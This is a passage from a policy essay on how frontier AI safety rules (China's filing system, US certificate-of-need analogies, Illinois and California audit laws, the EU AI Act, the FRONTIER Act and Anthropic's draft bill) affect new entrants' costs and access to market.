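A published standard would help entrants even if officials refused just as many models. Suppose that after spending the first $50 million, the entrant could find out whether its model would meet the standard. Seven times in ten it would continue and gain $100 million. The other three times it would stop and lose only $50 million. Its expected gain would be $70 million minus $15 million, or $55 million, compared with $10 million if it learns the answer only at the end. In this example, $45 million of the harm comes from not knowing earlier, since the refusal rate is the same in both cases.

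That is probably too optimistic for biology, because a dangerous capability may not appear until late in training, after the developer has spent most of the money. But a developer that knew the standard could at least decide early to remove certain data, or to build the filters officials would ask for.

Large laboratories can also spread the risk of refusal. If a laboratory develops five such models and each has an independent 70% chance of approval, the chance that officials refuse all five is about 0.2%, while the entrant has a 30% chance of losing its only model. Discretion can remove this protection. If officials refuse models because they dislike the company, the five decisions aren't independent, and the laboratory could lose all five models. This is perhaps the main reason a large laboratory might prefer a strict published standard to a lenient official.

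### China's registration system

China has had something closer to a real pre-approval rule since August 2023. Its Interim Measures for generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes chatbots. Companies that use a model only internally don't need to register. The Chinese word for the procedure means "filing", but it works more like approval, as pesticide "registration" does in the United States, because a company can't safely launch until the authorities accept the filing.

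Many firms have obtained approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, announced that 302 services had completed registration by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. Another 105 products had gone through a simpler local procedure because they used a model that someone else had already registered. The eleven companies that reportedly received approval within the first month included large companies such as Baidu, but also Baichuan, a start-up less than six months old.

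One reason may be that applicants know roughly what they have to show. A 2024 technical standard requires a company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. A newcomer can run all of these tests on its own model before it applies.

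Officials still have plenty of discretion, because they have to decide what an acceptable answer is. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that it had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation. The company asked its peers what to change and passed the second time, after a process that took months. A company with well-connected peers can presumably make a better guess at what officials will accept. The regulator doesn't routinely publish waiting times or refusals, so it is hard to say how typical this company's experience was.

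The 302 services are therefore good evidence that compulsory approval can leave more than a handful of firms in a market. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because many were specialised products, such as customer-service assistants, and we can't count the companies that gave up or never applied. The Chinese tests also deal mostly with political and otherwise illegal content. Officials can judge such content by reading a model's answers, but they can't judge that way whether the model would help someone grow a virus.

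### When existing firms can object

The best-known example of a discretionary approval system that does protect incumbents is the one for American hospitals. In most states, a company that wants to open a hospital, or sometimes to buy an expensive scanner, must first get a certificate of need by convincing state officials that the area needs the new service. Existing hospitals can usually object, and their objections can lead to hearings and appeals that last for months or years. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department have long argued that hospitals use this process to delay or keep out competitors.

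Legislators introduced these laws mainly to control costs, because they feared that hospitals with empty beds would find ways to fill them. Congress pushed states to adopt them in 1974 and repealed the federal requirement in 1986. About a third of the states have since dropped most or all of their programmes, so economists can compare them with the states that kept theirs.

*Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care* (Stratmann and Koopman, 2016) found that states with certificate-of-need laws had about 30% fewer hospitals per person than states without them, though this is a correlation and the states may differ in other ways. *Are Certificate-of-Need Laws Barriers to Entry?* (Stratmann and Baker, 2016) gives better evidence about who gets excluded. It found that the laws were associated with roughly a third to two-thirds less scanning by independent clinics, depending on the type of scan,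 but with no clear change in scanning by hospitals. If the laws had simply suppressed unnecessary scans, hospitals should have done fewer of them too.

The welfare results are more mixed. Pennsylvania let its law expire in 1996, and hospitals that had never offered heart bypass surgery began to do so. *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad, 2010) found that more patients were then treated by better surgeons. But each new programme was expensive to set up, and the paper concluded that the overall effect on welfare was roughly neutral. As in Schmalensee's model, a new competitor can benefit customers without clearly benefiting society.

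The most harmful feature of these laws is that officials must decide whether an area needs another hospital. Existing hospitals can argue that it doesn't, and the better they already serve the area, the more convincing they are. Under a biological misuse rule, officials would decide whether a model is dangerous, which doesn't depend on how many models are already on sale. A rival could still exaggerate a danger, but it couldn't block a release by arguing that customers have enough choice.

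The Fable episode resembled certificate-of-need hearings in one way, since a complaint from another company, Amazon, started it. Amazon sells access to AI models, including its own, so it could gain from a competitor's trouble. But it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and according to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy raised concerns about every laboratory. The public evidence doesn't suggest that he was trying to shut out a rival.

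Companies should be allowed to report each other's safety problems, because few outsiders are as able to find them. The problem in June was that Anthropic received no written version of the complaint from the government and had only 90 minutes to answer it. Competitors would find it much harder to exploit officials who had to show the accused developer the evidence and, except in an emergency, test it before acting. A start-up would need that protection more than Anthropic did, since it would have no technical team to spare for talks in Washington and no direct access to the Treasury Secretary.

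## Which rules lie between publication and approval?

Several laws and bills of 2026 add an outside check on developers, such as a yearly audit or a government power to halt a model already on sale. The release test groups them all with SB 53, because a developer can still launch without anyone's consent. But they differ a lot in cost and in how easily they could become approval rules.

### An annual audit in Illinois

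SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law in July 2026. It copies most of SB 53, including the computing and revenue thresholds, and adds a compulsory audit. From January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. A developer that passes $500 million later has 90 days to hire its first auditor.

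The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which includes following the developer's own safety framework. A framework with few commitments leaves the auditor very little to check, but if the developer has committed to having an outside team attack a model's biological safeguards before launch, the auditor can ask for the team's results.

The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and without taking notes. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

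Developers don't have to wait for an audit before releasing a model. The audit covers the company once a year, so most models will go on sale between audits, and a bad report doesn't oblige anyone to withdraw a model. The report would be useful evidence for the state's Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift towards independent verification. That's fair, although the developer still writes most of the standard it is audited against.

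### Private verifiers in California

California's legislators dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 in 2025. In 2026 they passed two laws about the people who carry out such audits, and Governor Newsom signed both on September 9.

SB 813 sets up "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess AI models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, says the framework is voluntary, will be overseen by a state agency, and includes requirements for the verifiers' expertise. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

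Under both laws, the state judges the verifier, and the developer needs nobody's permission to release a model. This arrangement is close to the certificate that an unknown start-up would probably prefer to a licence.

A voluntary certificate can become hard to refuse if enough depends on it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. Investors would probably have treated such a certificate as compulsory. A company with a slow verifier would have been exposed to lawsuits from which its certified rivals were immune.

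### Restriction after release in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, and keep the models secure. Legislators left the details to the Code of Practice. A developer that follows the Code reports to the EU's AI Office but doesn't need the office's approval before launching a model. After launch, the European Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

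Under the Code, a developer must use external evaluators unless its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or it can't find suitable experts, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the think tank CSIS. The second exception matters for competition because it stops a shortage of evaluators from becoming a ban. Industry representatives complained that the Code went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on the Code's technical safeguards, replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

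The European rules reach much smaller companies than the American ones. At the 2023 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cost about $10 million. The AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so a newcomer can't be certain of avoiding the rules by staying under it.

Like any power that officials use after release, the Commission's would do almost nothing about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

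### The federal drafts of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require a developer with revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed auditor every six months to check whether it was following its safety framework. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also stop states from regulating how developers build models. Both the audit rules and the limit on state law would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

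Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft and put its safety rules in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The act has three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations | A report with each model, and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over three years | A safety framework and an annual audit |
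| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The hypothetical entrant spends $200 million on a model, so it would need to develop five in three years before it could count as large. In the seven weeks between the draft and the bill, Obernolte and Trahan moved the licensed checks from companies with $500 million of revenue to companies many times bigger, which was an improvement for a company trying to catch up.

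But the bill keeps one weakness of SB 53's revenue threshold. A developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on models and sold nothing would not need a framework or an audit.

The verifier for a very large developer would check whether the developer keeps its promises and also judge whether its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was good enough.

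None of this delays a launch, but a separate section lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

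This power would apply to every frontier developer, including the hypothetical entrant. A 45-day order just before launch would cut the entrant's expected gain from $100 million to about $26 million, and a 90-day order after that would turn the gain into a loss of about $103 million. These orders would presumably be rare, however. A 2% chance of the longer suspension would reduce the entrant's expected gain by only about $4 million, whereas a three-month review of every model would be certain to cost it $141 million.

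Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

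The judge is a strong protection against arbitrary decisions, but the department would find it very hard to make the required showing for biology. If tests can't rule out that a model would help someone make a pathogen, they probably can't prove that it poses a near-term risk of mass casualties either. The department might have to wait for evidence of a plot.

| Rule | Fixed cost | Delay before release | Official discretion |
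|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit above $500 million of revenue | None | Little, since a court decides on penalties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Only for developers that choose verification | None | Over who may verify or audit |
| EU AI Act with the Code | Evaluations, often by outsiders, for models above 10^25 operations | No wait for approval | Considerable, mostly after release |
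| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed audit every six months above $500 million of revenue | None | Over auditors' licences |
| FRONTIER Act | Small for most entrants, heavy for the largest firms | None without an emergency order | Moderate, with written reasons and court review |
| Anthropic's draft | Regular outside review of the largest firms | None unless a judge halts the model | Little |

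### How an audit could become an approval

An audit law can start to work like an approval rule without any amendment, most simply if there are too few auditors. Illinois calls for auditors who have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer. Few auditors are likely to qualify, because many of the people who know the subject best work for the laboratories or own shares in them.

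Suppose there were two qualified firms, each able to do one three-month audit at a time. Together they could do eight audits a year, about enough for the five to eight companies above the $500 million line. If there were a ninth company, the newest would probably have to wait, since an auditor with a choice of clients has good reason to keep the large ones. If the law required an audit every six months, as the June draft did, the same two firms could serve only four companies.

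In Illinois, the ninth company could still release its models, although it would be breaking the law and might have to pay $1 million. That penalty is much less restrictive than a ban. The shortage would become an approval problem if a law barred companies from operating without a current audit. Illinois already bars large developers from operating in the state until they file a registration form and pay a fee. Legislators could easily extend that bar to audits without realizing that they had created an approval requirement.

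The FRONTIER Act addresses the shortage of verifiers by delaying the requirement to use one. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department first licensed one with room for a client. That is sensible, though a single small verifier with room for one client would start the one-year period for all of them. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report each year on barriers to entry for verifiers.

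Vague standards are a subtler problem. An Illinois auditor mostly compares what a company did with what it promised, so two auditors should usually reach similar answers. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits and might contribute to an epidemic costing $1 trillion. If the chance of the epidemic is one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes, but at one in fifty the expected harm is $20 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure the risk well enough to choose between those numbers, so the result would depend on the verifier's judgement.

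That standard would also put newcomers at a disadvantage if legislators extended it to smaller firms. A model with 100 million users brings far more benefit than an identical one with 100,000, but one user is enough to start an epidemic, so the popular model could pass while the newcomer's failed.

A verifier would also have reasons to be either strict or lenient. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The verifier's safest course is therefore to report many problems and recommend many remedies, since, like an official who expects to be blamed for a mistaken approval, it has reason to be cautious. But developers choose and pay their verifiers, and they may prefer a lenient one. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a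 catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct. It is hard to predict whether verifiers would tend to be strict or lenient.

Fathom, the organisation behind SB 813, thinks competition among licensed verifiers will improve their methods and the threat of losing their licences will keep them honest. This could work for harms that show up often, but with biological attacks, years might pass before anyone learned that a verifier had been too lenient.

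As introduced, the FRONTIER Act requires the department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Those rules could come close to giving a verifier a veto, which the Act doesn't expressly grant. If they required a developer to fix every serious problem before its next launch, the verifier's opinion would in effect decide the release date.

Customers can have the same effect without any rule. If a cautious bank wanted a clean audit report as well as a safety framework, a company below the revenue threshold might have to buy an audit to win the contract. California's registry could help by listing auditors the bank was likely to trust.

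### Do transparency rules grow into approval rules?

Opponents of transparency laws often argue that legislators who start by asking for documents will end up deciding which models may exist. The record so far offers some evidence for this claim, but not enough to establish it.

Individual bills have mostly moved in the other direction. New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation and banned models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the final version does neither. SB 53 gained an audit requirement in July 2025 and lost it by September. CSIS found that industry opposition made such requirements fragile, and that the American bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies were already doing. The newer state bills omit SB 1047's full-shutdown requirement.

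However, the duties have grown across states and over time, from publication to audits. Less than a year after California dropped compulsory audits, Illinois enacted them with unanimous support in its House, and California then passed its two laws on verifiers. Michigan is considering a bill that would require an outside check, while a bill in Massachusetts would make it optional.

No American legislature has moved from requiring audits of AI to requiring approval. The best evidence that one might is the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's account of the June draft mentions nothing similar, but the bill included the power by late July. In between, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline for 18 days. The timing suggests that the sponsors were at least partly responding to that suspension. The bill would also restrain officials, because the new power would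 be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could still suspend a model for 18 days, but would have to state the basis for the order and what would end it.

The suspension does not fit the claim well, because officials used export-control law, which is decades old and unrelated to transparency reports. CSIS traces the White House's interest in reviewing models before release to Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed officials. Frightening capabilities seem to push governments towards requiring approval whether or not a transparency law exists. Such a law might even slow that process if it gives officials a better option than improvising.

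American drug regulation took decades to move from inspection to approval, and the record on AI covers only about a year. One serious biological incident could change legislators' minds faster than any of the bills discussed here.

### After the November elections

No federal bill on frontier safety had become law by the end of November 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December. The Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

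The next version may be stricter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the July version would have displaced all state rules on audits and transparency.

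That change could affect compliance costs more than any single duty, because developers might have to satisfy the federal government and several states at once. Illinois has partly prepared for this by letting developers comply with its rules by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, provided that the federal law also requires independent audits. A company that grew past $500 million could then pay for one audit instead of two.

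President Trump can still veto a bill, and Democrats are 31 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, so the next audit law may well come from one of those states.

### Who backed which rule?

In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models. By 2026 it was supporting much lighter rules. It endorsed Illinois's SB 315, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Mondaq. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and was circulating its own federal draft by November.

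Other businesses objected even to the lighter rules. Citizen Portal reported that the California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed AB 1405 as drafted, arguing that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a registry without clear ones would encourage inconsistent audits and distrust. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has argued that governments should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how developers build models, and that start-ups can't afford to follow different rules in every state.

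The cost of complying with different state rules is a real concern, but it is a weak objection to the laws that have passed, because their revenue threshold exempts small start-ups from most of the duties. The objection would be much stronger against a licence, or against audits that customers demanded from every company.

Salop and Scheffman's work on raising rivals' costs suggests that a rule protects a large laboratory if it costs a rival more than it costs the laboratory. This seems a better test than the laboratory's support for the rule, which people often treat as proof.

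OpenAI's call for licensing looks suspicious by that test. A licence would have applied to newcomers as well, but OpenAI had the leading model and the money to wait for a decision. The company may also have been sincerely worried.

OpenAI's support for SB 315 is different, because the audit falls on OpenAI rather than a small competitor. The law could still favour OpenAI slightly over a company that has just crossed the law's threshold. If an audit and its paperwork cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.33% of revenue for a company earning $600 million and 0.01% for one earning $20 billion. But there are cheaper ways to hurt a rival than supporting a law that requires an annual audit of your own company. It seems more likely that OpenAI already did most of what the law requires and preferred one predictable standard to many different ones. Its endorsement is good evidence that the law costs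 OpenAI little, but we can infer little from it about the cost to other companies.

Anthropic's draft protects Anthropic mainly from the government. That is understandable after an 18-day suspension, and a small company would benefit even more from a judge's involvement. The threshold in the policy framework behind the draft is less favorable to newcomers. It would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. That includes a laboratory with huge spending and no sales, which the state laws and the FRONTIER Act miss. Covering such a laboratory would close a safety gap, but it would also put new costs on the kind of newcomer that Anthropic might worry about.

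For small firms, it matters more who would get the protection. If the bar on suspensions by other agencies covered only the developers large enough to owe the duties, it would protect Anthropic from another letter like the one that took its models offline, but officials could still send one to a start-up.
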